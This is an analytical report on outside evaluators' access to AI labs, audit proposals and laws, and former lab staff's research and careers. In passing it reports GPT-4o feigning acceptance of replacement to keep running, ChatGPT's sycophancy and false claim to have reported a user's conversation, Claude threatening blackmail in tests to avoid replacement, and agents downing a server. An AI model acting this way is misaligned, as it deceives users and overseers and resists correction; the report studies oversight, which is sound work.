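Outside organizations had access to some internal models before that fall. In a pilot between mid-February and mid-March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs. Altman said giving them "employee-like access" was a great idea.

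Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give a METR team such access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

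Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. That right is valuable because METR can at least object publicly if the company redacts too much.

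The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. METR also takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. AVERI's rule is less strict and allows donations from employees who are not executives. At AVERI's planned cost per person, six staff would cost about $2.8 million a year, which METR has to raise elsewhere.

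OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organizations, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary:

| Assessor and lab | What the assessor can study | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
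| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and safety documents | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may request other redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

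Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can talk to OpenAI's staff but can publish what they learn that way only if the company formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the program falls short of Altman's pledge, though it may satisfy the voluntary accord OpenAI signed at the White House in September. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work for OpenAI. Many safety researchers shared his disappointment, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

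The nonprofit Transluce set out its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, that is "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, pays for computing but not for the work, and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can't publish results on any internal-only model.

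That restriction removes much of the benefit for outside researchers. Transluce's public report will cover released models, which outsiders can already test to some extent. Outside the company, only the committee will see Transluce's results on unreleased models. There may be good security reasons for this, but it does not narrow the gap between public and private knowledge.

### Whether an individual can get access

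Every recipient named in these agreements is an organization, and no comparable program for individuals appears to exist. The nearest precedent is the early model access that OpenAI offered Brundage, a well-known former adviser, when he left. OpenAI made the offer to him personally, before he had an organization, and did not promise him internal test results. Labs also invite individual experts to probe models before release, but the labs usually set the task and the confidentiality terms.

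An individual would struggle to meet the new conditions. The work takes weeks or months on site, and METR and Transluce do it without payment from the labs. Anthropic also says evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. Many of its former employees can't sell most of their shares until the lockup ends in about May 2027, so they can't meet that condition before then. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could also be an obstacle for people who recently worked there.

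Former staff can regain inside access by joining or founding an assessor. Beth Barnes, for example, was an alignment researcher at OpenAI before she founded METR. But this means giving up solo work and taking on new confidentiality duties. Researchers who work alone with public models can publish whatever they find, whereas embedded assessors see far more but have to let the company remove parts of their reports. SB 53 also protects embedded assessors less than it protects the company's employees.

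## What they published and what came of it

Since 2024, former lab staff have published a long paper on auditing, tests of ChatGPT, newspaper articles, technical standards, a court brief and a book of stories. It is hard to show that any of this changed a company's practice or a law, because they mostly took up causes that others were already promoting. Citation counts are little help in measuring influence, since most of the work is under two years old and academic databases rarely index newsletters.

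### How an AI audit would work

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that accompanied AVERI's launch, is the most ambitious of these works. Brundage's coauthors include Steven Adler and Cullen O'Keefe. None of the 48 authors lists a frontier lab as an affiliation. Only Brundage vouches for the whole paper, since the others worked on parts of it and don't necessarily agree with the rest.

The paper uses AVERI's definition of an audit, in which outsiders with access to unpublished information both verify a company's claims and judge its practices against standards. This excludes tests that outsiders run on released models without that access, and reviews by a company's internal audit department, which isn't independent.

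Brundage and his coauthors want auditors to examine whole companies, because testing one model can mislead them about the company. They call this mistake an "abstraction error." Suppose a company's public chatbot passes every test while its engineers use a stronger model internally, without the same safeguards. An auditor who examined only the chatbot would misjudge the company, even though the test results were accurate.

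They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on a given audit, since no auditor can check everything. They say there is "very high uncertainty" about the costs.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could catch | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of one system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
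| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, internal records, staff interviews | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
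| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what staff tell them. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get, which should expose sloppiness but could easily miss fraud. AAL-3 auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 is for cases where someone with a lot of money and skill may be trying to cheat, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

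The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its guess was that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. On this scale, the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 are modest. Transluce's six-week project looks roughly like AAL-1. Apollo Research has four months, model checkpoints and access to staff, which is closer to AAL-2.

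The proposal has several gaps, most of which Brundage and his coauthors acknowledge. They wrote it for models whose weights the developer keeps secret, and much of it doesn't apply to models that anyone can download. Auditors also need standards, and existing laws contain few. Without standards, an auditor can only check whether a company follows the policies it wrote for itself, so a company with weak policies could pass easily.

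Payment is also a problem. In other industries, letting companies choose and pay their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The paper calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026 without settling on one.

The proposal would bar anyone with direct equity in a lab from leading an audit of it, including former staff who still own shares. Recent employees could instead work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks.

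### The audit requirement in Illinois

Less than six months after Brundage's paper appeared, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). But legislators had the idea before the paper existed, so the timing is weak evidence that the paper led to the law. New York's legislature had already passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act, though the requirement was dropped in later negotiations, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had also sought an audit requirement in California.

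OpenAI and Anthropic, which are more powerful than a small think tank, also backed the Illinois bill, while much of the industry lobbied against it. Nobody can say how much of the credit belongs to AVERI, the two companies or the other groups involved. The bill was also broader than the paper's formal recommendation, which was that governments should require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defense. Brundage and his coauthors discussed a general legal requirement but did not endorse a particular version.

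In another respect, the law requires less than they asked for. According to NYU Stern, auditors will check whether companies comply with their own safety frameworks. This is only part of what the paper defines as an audit, and a company with weak policies could still pass.

The trade association NetChoice opposed the audit clause, arguing that nobody could comply with it. The bill required auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," but Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, objected that frontier AI safety had no such standards and no system for certifying auditors. She argued that companies would risk penalties of up to $3 million for failing to meet an impossible requirement. She asked legislators to remove the clause and suggested that they could first commission a study of whether qualified auditors existed.

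Her description of the field was largely accurate. Brundage and his coauthors also call for an accreditation program, more auditors and better standards. But Bos wanted the standards in place before the duty took effect, while the law's supporters were betting that a deadline would get the standards written and the auditors trained. Illinois has allowed about eighteen months for this. Brundage himself wrote at AVERI's launch that auditors must not end up "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines.

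Bos also warned that compliance costs would hurt startups more than large companies. That objection is weak against the audit clause, which covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million audit would cost such a company less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, says people broadly expect that labs could hire the four largest accounting firms. Labs might also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum such as METR, Transluce and AVERI, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. If too few other auditors are ready by 2028, AVERI may come under pressure to drop its policy of not selling audits.

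Similar ideas have appeared in Congress. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the draft act has a section on third-party audits. The full name of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes "Independent Evaluation." Both fit the paper's program, but legislators could have taken the idea from financial audits without having read the paper.

There is little doubt about AVERI's effect on practice in one case, because the institute helped carry out its own proposal. The paper listed confidential testing at scale as a research priority, since earlier trials with secure enclaves had used only small models that no company sold. In August 2026, AVERI took part in the enclave test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial product.

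The connection with METR's access to Anthropic is much looser. *Frontier AI Auditing* had suggested embedding auditors in companies with roughly an employee's access and giving them company devices. Anthropic did both for METR that October. But the paper modeled embedding on the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants, and Anthropic could have taken the idea from there too.

### Standards

The paper is too general for an auditor to work from. The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets more specific terms for an assessment. Evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company, and their pay must not depend on what they find. AVERI staff and other forum members helped write the standard, so it isn't the work of former lab employees alone.

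Brundage wants a more detailed standard that settles practical questions, such as when a company should show auditors how it trained a model and whether those discussions should take place on its premises. He also wants a body to inspect the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee firms that audit public companies. An AI version would need the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. AVERI lacks that power and can only apply what Brundage calls "soft pressure."

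Guidelight, Adler and Page Hedley's organization, has also begun to write standards for AI companies. Its first standards are too new to judge by whether companies follow them. The Illinois law could make such work unusually important, because it refers to generally accepted standards without supplying any. The standards the field has accepted by 2028 may therefore determine what counts as a legally adequate audit, so Guidelight, AVERI, the accounting firms and the labs all have a reason to try to write them.

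### Adler's tests of ChatGPT

Adler's best-known research used material that needed no permission from OpenAI. In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had already withdrawn the update when Fortune (2025) quoted Adler about it on May 1, so he can't take credit for the repair. A week later, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), he explained that OpenAI had not run the right tests and so did not know the model was breaking the company's own rules. He had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, so he was well placed to notice a missing test. He also ran his own tests to find out whether the repair had worked.

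In June he published an experiment on whether GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, would let a safer program replace it. He told the model to play software that people's safety depended on. Zeff (2025) describes one version in *ChatGPT will avoid being shut down in some life-threatening scenarios*, in which the model played "ScubaGPT," software that divers might rely on. The model could then either let the safer program replace it or only pretend to. Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user* reports that other versions involved diabetics' blood sugar, an autopilot and soldiers on a battlefield.

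GPT-4o kept itself running in up to 72% of trials in one scenario and as few as 18% in another, according to Best of AI's *ChatGPT will avoid being shut down in some life-threatening scenarios* (2025), a summary of the original news report. The results varied too much between scenarios for a single percentage to describe the model's general behavior. The model was also playing a character, and its choices may reflect how stories about such software usually go. The experiment is still a useful warning that a developer who put the model in a safety product could not assume it would stop running when it should.

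Adler's most detailed analysis concerned Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness. Zeff (2025) recounts in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* how Brooks talked with ChatGPT over 21 days in May 2025 until he believed he had discovered a form of mathematics that could take down the internet. The conversation ran to more than a million words.

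Adler analyzed it with classifiers, programs that label text automatically. OpenAI had developed these with MIT to detect behavior that can harm users emotionally, and released them publicly. They marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness, Futurism reports. The sample was 200 messages, according to All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions*, a rewrite of another outlet's article.

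If Adler drew those messages at random, the 85% figure has a sampling error of only about five points either way. A bigger problem is that the percentages have no comparison, so they don't show how much worse the Brooks conversation was than a normal one. ChatGPT may also agree almost constantly with someone planning a birthday party. And because the Brooks conversation was selected for being extreme, the figures don't show how often such conversations occur.

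In the transcript, ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it had no ability to do. According to a separate Futurism article, the claim was so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, briefly wondered whether the company had added the feature. Brooks had also written to OpenAI's support staff himself, without success. Adler recommended that the company add experts trained to handle such reports to its support teams. He told Fortune (2025) that the "human safety nets" seemed to have failed in this case.

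OpenAI became more careful about such conversations in 2025, but many people besides Adler were pushing for that. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman had analyzed the Brooks transcript for The New York Times in August, two months before he did. Before Adler published, OpenAI had also released GPT-5, reportedly a less flattering model (Longreads, 2025), and the parents of Adam Raine, who died after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, had sued the company. Adler's contribution was to show that OpenAI already had classifiers that could have flagged the problem. It is doubtful that this finding had much effect, since according to All Global News, OpenAI did not commit to building the classifiers into its products.

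Academic researchers have since supplied some of the comparisons that Adler's analysis lacked. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, clinicians rated 474 answers from three versions of ChatGPT to 158 prompts. Half the prompts imitated psychotic thinking and half were controls. With the free version, the odds of an inappropriate answer were about 26 times higher for the psychotic prompts. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) covers 56 conversations of 20 turns each and compares answers from the API with those from chat products, which researchers rarely test. Adler's evidence from Brooks also came from a chat product, and experiments are unlikely to match its length.

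### Articles, essays and stories

Adler also took the subject to a wider audience. On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published a post on how ChatGPT handled users in mental distress. The next day, The New York Times published an opinion article in which Adler challenged the company's assurances on the subject. Santa Clara University quotes an earlier passage from his newsletter, in which he wrote that companies tend to release information that makes them look good. The Times article may have made readers more skeptical of OpenAI's figures, but there is rarely evidence that an opinion article had such an effect.

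Adler had to rely on public evidence for his 2026 essay on OpenAI's hacking investigation. If he was writing about the Hugging Face hack, he had a lot of it, including a technical report from OpenAI and a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, both published on August 26. A former tester can help readers interpret such reports and notice what is missing from them, but is less likely to break news.

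Richard Ngo's research essays are much less tied to current events. They deal with how agents with different goals can combine into a larger one, which is difficult. Suppose three people choose between two plans by adding up how strongly each wants them. Two give plan A a score of 2 each, and the third gives plan B a score of 3, so A wins by 4 to 3. But if the third person exaggerates and claims a 10, B wins. Any group that decides this way rewards its members for lying, so a theory of stable groups has to explain what keeps members honest or how they stay together even when they lie.

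Ngo's essays may eventually help people design AI systems made of many cooperating agents. For now, their influence would appear mainly in other theorists' work. *The Gentle Romance*, his December 2025 collection of stories about AI, can reach people who would never read a research essay, though it would be even harder to connect a lab's decision to a story than to an essay.

### The fight over OpenAI's structure

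The clearest changes followed the legal campaigns, but former employees were only part of a large coalition. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and kept the nonprofit in control when it created a for-profit arm in 2019. By the end of 2024 its leaders planned to end that control. Elon Musk, a cofounder, was already suing over the company's departure from its original mission.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to accept an amicus brief, a filing from people who are not parties to a case but have relevant information. The group included Adler, Ngo, Rosie Campbell, Gretchen Krueger and Daniel Kokotajlo, but not Brundage. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit people like them. Only people who had worked at OpenAI could describe what its leaders had told the staff, though law professors could explain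 a charity's duties better.

Later that month, a campaign called Not For Private Gain sent an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. Hedley was a lead organizer. Former OpenAI employees signed it alongside legal scholars and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. They asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in charge.

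On May 5, less than four weeks after the brief and two weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, whose offices had been looking into the plan for months. Meta and a coalition of California nonprofits had also objected, and Musk's lawsuit was ongoing. The former employees may have strengthened the position of the attorneys general, but the reversal would have been possible without them.

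OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that October and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The one the campaign considers most important requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The nonprofit's safety committee also kept the power to halt a model's release. The campaign still calls the outcome "a major loss for the public."

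Its September 2026 update checks OpenAI's record against each concession. Five people from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, signed it. They rate OpenAI as follows:

| Rating | Concessions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

Most of the "presumed" ratings reflect an absence of evidence. For example, OpenAI's leaders have promised to meet the attorneys general regularly, but nothing about the timing or content of those meetings is public.

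One of the three potential breaches concerns the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters. Not For Private Gain bases this claim mainly on the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4 the agents brought down one of OpenAI's servers. The company repaired it and restarted the tests three days later. These facts are good evidence of poor judgment, but they don't establish that any director put profit ahead of the mission. Showing that would require board records that outsiders can't see, so the evidence supports little more than the campaign's wording, "potentially noncompliant."

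The other two concern the resources OpenAI gives its nonprofit and the independence of its directors. The campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit's safety committee consists of part-time board members.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified at the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for model releases to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. But OpenAI had given the committee the authority to delay releases in 2024, before the campaign began. The concessions preserved that authority, so the delays can't simply be credited to the campaign.

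In the update, the campaign asks OpenAI to disclose when the committee has used its powers, what it knew before the hack and whether its rights would survive a stock market listing. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and its first annual report on the mission was due around the same time. The campaign cannot enforce any of this. Its work is useful mainly because the attorneys general can, and because few other people would go through 20 legal promises one by one.

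### What a lab might have published

Brundage had already proposed third-party auditing in a large joint paper while he worked at OpenAI, so the basic idea could pass publication review. Parts of the 2026 paper might not have passed, because Brundage and his coauthors advise auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they treat deliberate deception by a lab as something to test for. Even if OpenAI had approved every word, its name on the paper would have been awkward because the company would have been helping to design its own inspection.

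Adler's shutdown experiment could probably have come from a lab. Only a month earlier, reports had described Claude threatening, in Anthropic's own tests, to blackmail engineers to avoid being replaced. OpenAI's staff could also have run the classifiers from his analysis of Brooks on far more conversations than one outsider could obtain, and might have learned how common the problem was. But it is hard to imagine the company letting an employee publish Adler's conclusion that it had built useful safety tools and apparently failed to use them.

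Leaving made less difference to what Ngo could write than it did for the others. OpenAI had given him a lot of freedom, and a theory of how agents combine or a short story about the future seldom threatens a company's products or legal position. He gained time and control over his agenda, but he might have published much of the same work as an employee.

OpenAI's current staff could not realistically have filed the amicus brief, because they would have been opposing their employer in court. Staff at other labs did not face that conflict, and Todor Markov, one of the twelve signatories, was working at Anthropic by then.

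## Why they did not go back to a lab or take a nonprofit job

OpenAI might well have approved some of what its former staff wrote after they left, and it would have paid them and given them models to study. Several people have publicly explained why they worked alone, joined a lab or took a nonprofit job. Most of them think AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about where one more careful person can do the most to prevent it.

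### Publication limits and the case for working alone

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025 after becoming frustrated with limits on what it could publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) repeats WIRED's account, which relied on unnamed sources. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm." At least one other team member had left in recent months. Some people told WIRED that the company had become wary of publishing work on job losses and preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

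OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, and that the team also studied where AI might cause disruption. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that he did not want to avoid hard subjects. But because OpenAI was also putting AI into the world, he wrote, people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes."

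Both accounts could be true. A company can hire more economists and publish more papers while holding back the few that would embarrass it, and outsiders couldn't tell without seeing the rejected drafts. Kwon's message suggests that company research and academic research have different purposes. An academic economist who finds that a product destroys jobs can publish the result and leave the remedy to others, while the company that sells the product will want to have a remedy, or at least a response, ready. That is reasonable for a company, but it gives economists a good reason to work elsewhere.

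Cunningham's complaint also makes Miles Brundage's more believable. The economic research team had been part of Brundage's AGI Readiness team until shortly before he left, and the two men objected to much the same thing eleven months apart. Neither case shows that publication limits lead people to work alone, since both men would also have avoided OpenAI's review at a university or a nonprofit.

The case for working alone depends more on credibility and choice of subject. A lab employee who warns about AI may seem to be promoting the lab's product, and one who criticizes a rival may seem to be acting as a competitor. Someone with no employer avoids both suspicions. Brundage still expected some people to dismiss him for his years in industry, and others for his connections with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that he had often criticized. He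 hoped that working outside industry would make such dismissals "obviously unfair to anyone paying close attention."

Brundage also wanted to study problems that no single company could solve, such as distrust between competitors. Each company may cut corners on safety because it assumes the others are doing so and has no way to check. An OpenAI employee could write a paper about this, but would have trouble persuading Google or Anthropic to accept OpenAI's solution. Brundage also expected to share his findings much faster than in industry.

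Leaving a lab does not remove every limit on speech. In November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers wanted release from their non-disclosure agreements so they could discuss AI risks publicly, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Resigning would have freed them from publication review, but probably not from those agreements.

### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

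Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written extensively about the danger of AI, made the most detailed argument for working in a lab. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He had not worked at a lab before, so his case can't show what would bring a former employee back. But he already had a salary and a public audience outside the industry, and he still thought a lab might be the better place for him.

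Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he wanted to help design Claude's model spec, the document that describes how the model should behave. He raises the objection that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their spec, in which case a better one would do little good. He gives this some weight, but thinks a model could also cause a disaster by following badly chosen instructions, and that the spec could affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. After years of writing about AI development from a distance, he also wanted to find out what his understanding of it was missing.

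He then answers several objections to safety-minded people working for AI companies at all:

| Objection | Carlsmith's answer |
|---|---|
| The company does more harm than good | He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but is less sure than he would like. One person's work could do good there even if the company did not. |
| Safety-minded people should try to slow AI down, and can do that better from outside | A slowdown buys time for technical safety work, which someone has to do. Labs can also help bring one about by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. |
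| Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety researchers | This is a real concern, and he is adding to it. He thinks this particular job suits him better than the alternatives. |
| Colleagues and money will change his views | He published his main views before joining and plans to keep talking to people who disagree. He will try to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave. |
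| Joining looks like an endorsement | It is partly one, since he prefers Anthropic to some competitors. He lists his disagreements so that readers don't infer too much. |

Carlsmith also worried that the job would stop him from writing frankly, so he settled the terms in advance. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his own work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also agreed to keep the communications staff informed about what he planned to write on AI. If this arrangement failed, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

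These terms weaken the argument that serious public writing requires resigning. An established author can probably get them more easily than a junior researcher, who has less to bargain with. They also still require company approval for writing on the subject where Carlsmith will have the most inside knowledge. He accepts that social pressure or lack of time could limit what he writes even if no one rejects a draft.

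Carlsmith joined the company even though he thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks the only good argument for trying to build it is that someone else will do so anyway, and he would prefer an enforceable halt until researchers know much more.

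Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, rejected that argument. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first," because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Coxon and Carlsmith both accept that competition drives the danger. Carlsmith thinks the world is better off with Anthropic in the race, while Coxon concluded that the company's good intentions did not make its conduct responsible. Nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic, so each man has to rely on judgment.

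Carlsmith's case is weaker on equity. A reader objected that someone who evaluates a model's rules should not stand to lose a fortune if he finds the model unsafe. Carlsmith agreed the conflict was real but planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider later. He mentioned donations, his family and the ability to fund his own projects. The equity might therefore let him fund independent work one day, but make it more expensive to leave the lab before then.

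### Which work belongs inside

Brundage agreed with much of this. He thought safety and security work at OpenAI could have an unusually large effect, and that some people needed to push for good policy from within. But he saw a stronger case for doing policy research outside.

The distinction makes sense because different people have to act on the results. A safety researcher who finds a fault in an unreleased model needs colleagues who can fix it before launch. A policy researcher who recommends audits has to convince legislators, who may trust the recommendation less if it comes from a company that would profit from weak audits.

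There are exceptions in both policy and technical work. Writing Claude's spec involves as much philosophy and policy as engineering, but Anthropic decides what goes into it, so Carlsmith would have had less influence as an outside critic. Steven Adler's tests of ChatGPT were technical safety work, and he could do them alone because the product was public.

### Changing labs

Jan Leike disagreed with OpenAI's priorities but was still willing to work at a lab. About two weeks after he left in May 2024, he was at Anthropic "to do basically the same job," as Fortune (2024) put it. He studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, which is hard to do without advanced models and a lot of computing power. Working alone would have given him the freedom to criticize OpenAI, but he had already criticized it when he left.

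Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's safety research on mental health, later made the same move. A chatbot's response to someone in distress depends heavily on how its developer trains it. As an independent researcher, she could have tested finished products and published their failures, but at a lab she could also help change the training.

Leike's move put a kind of pressure on OpenAI that a solo researcher can't, because the company lost his work to a competitor. Fortune saw the move as a sign that a reputation for safety might help companies recruit, at a time when experienced researchers and engineers were reportedly getting pay packages of up to $10 million.

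But changing labs doesn't help someone who objects to the race itself. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic, resigned after four months and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly."

Most technical staff who leave a lab still seem to move to a rival. Among people who left Google DeepMind in the twelve months before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the data company Zeki in Fortune (2026). The figures cover researchers and advanced engineers, and safety staff may behave differently. But they help correct the impression given by the farewell essays, most of which come from people who did something less usual.

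### Benton, Engels and METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that many safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if the companies continue, the researchers may take part in enormous harm.

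He sees slowing the whole industry together as a way out. He writes that even holding progress to its current pace could be a win, because the companies are trying to go much faster. He is optimistic that people can build the technical means to enforce such a limit. But companies that agreed to slow down together could face antitrust claims, and politicians lack the will to act.

Benton thinks such will is unlikely to appear while nobody outside the companies can see their most advanced systems. A lab could lose control of a model without the public ever knowing. He joined METR partly to show that independent checks are possible. He also wants companies to report accidents and near-misses, disclose how fast their models are improving, and submit to outside assessment against minimum standards.

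The weakest step in Benton's argument is the one from public knowledge to political action. The Hugging Face hack became public within weeks, but by mid-September none of the AI bills that House committees had cleared that summer had reached the floor. Two months is a short time for Congress, so this doesn't refute Benton. It does suggest that better information may be necessary but not enough.

Benton thinks that competition leads every lab to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack partly by luck. He did not present his move as a judgment on Anthropic in particular. Someone with these views has little to gain from joining another lab.

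Josh Engels made a similar choice at about the same time. He had enjoyed working on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. According to *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026), he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI to join METR, which surprised some of his friends and family. He thinks the companies are working towards AI that builds ever smarter successors before anyone knows how to make it safe. At METR he plans to study how misalignment arises in training, test existing safeguards and examine whether the industry is on track to solve the problem.

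Bilal Chughtai, who had also worked on safety at DeepMind, announced his resignation days later. He said his next role would be to help more people work effectively on catastrophic risk, which could mean a nonprofit job, a new organization or something else. Engels and Chughtai are recent public critics from DeepMind's former safety staff, though Kanchwala describes their complaints as about the industry, not DeepMind's own conduct.

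### What a salary, colleagues and access are worth

Engels's plans show why an experimenter might choose a nonprofit over working alone. He would ideally compare versions of a model from different stages of its training to find out where misalignment comes from. METR can see some of this material, while a solo researcher would have to study small open models and hope the results applied to much larger ones.

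A salary also lets researchers spend less time thinking about funding. Someone who lives on six-month grants has to start looking for the next one well before the current one ends, and may choose a project because it will finish in time. At a nonprofit, other people usually raise the money, though the staff still depend on those fundraisers succeeding.

Colleagues are useful partly because they notice what an author has missed. Adler's analysis of Allan Brooks's long conversation with ChatGPT did not compare it with an ordinary one, and a coworker might have asked for that comparison before publication. Solo researchers can send drafts to friends, as Brundage did, but friends have their own work and no duty to check the data.

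Some people still had reasons to forgo a lab or nonprofit job. Richard Ngo can do his theoretical work with few of a lab's resources, and Gretchen Krueger opposes the AI race, so she has few institutions to choose from. People with large savings may also value control of their time more than a salary.

Brundage's early idea of a "semi-autonomous" project inside an existing organization suggests that he objected to following other people's agendas, not to working in an institution. Such a project would have given him administrative help and perhaps a salary without a manager choosing his research questions.

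### Polite exits and public ones

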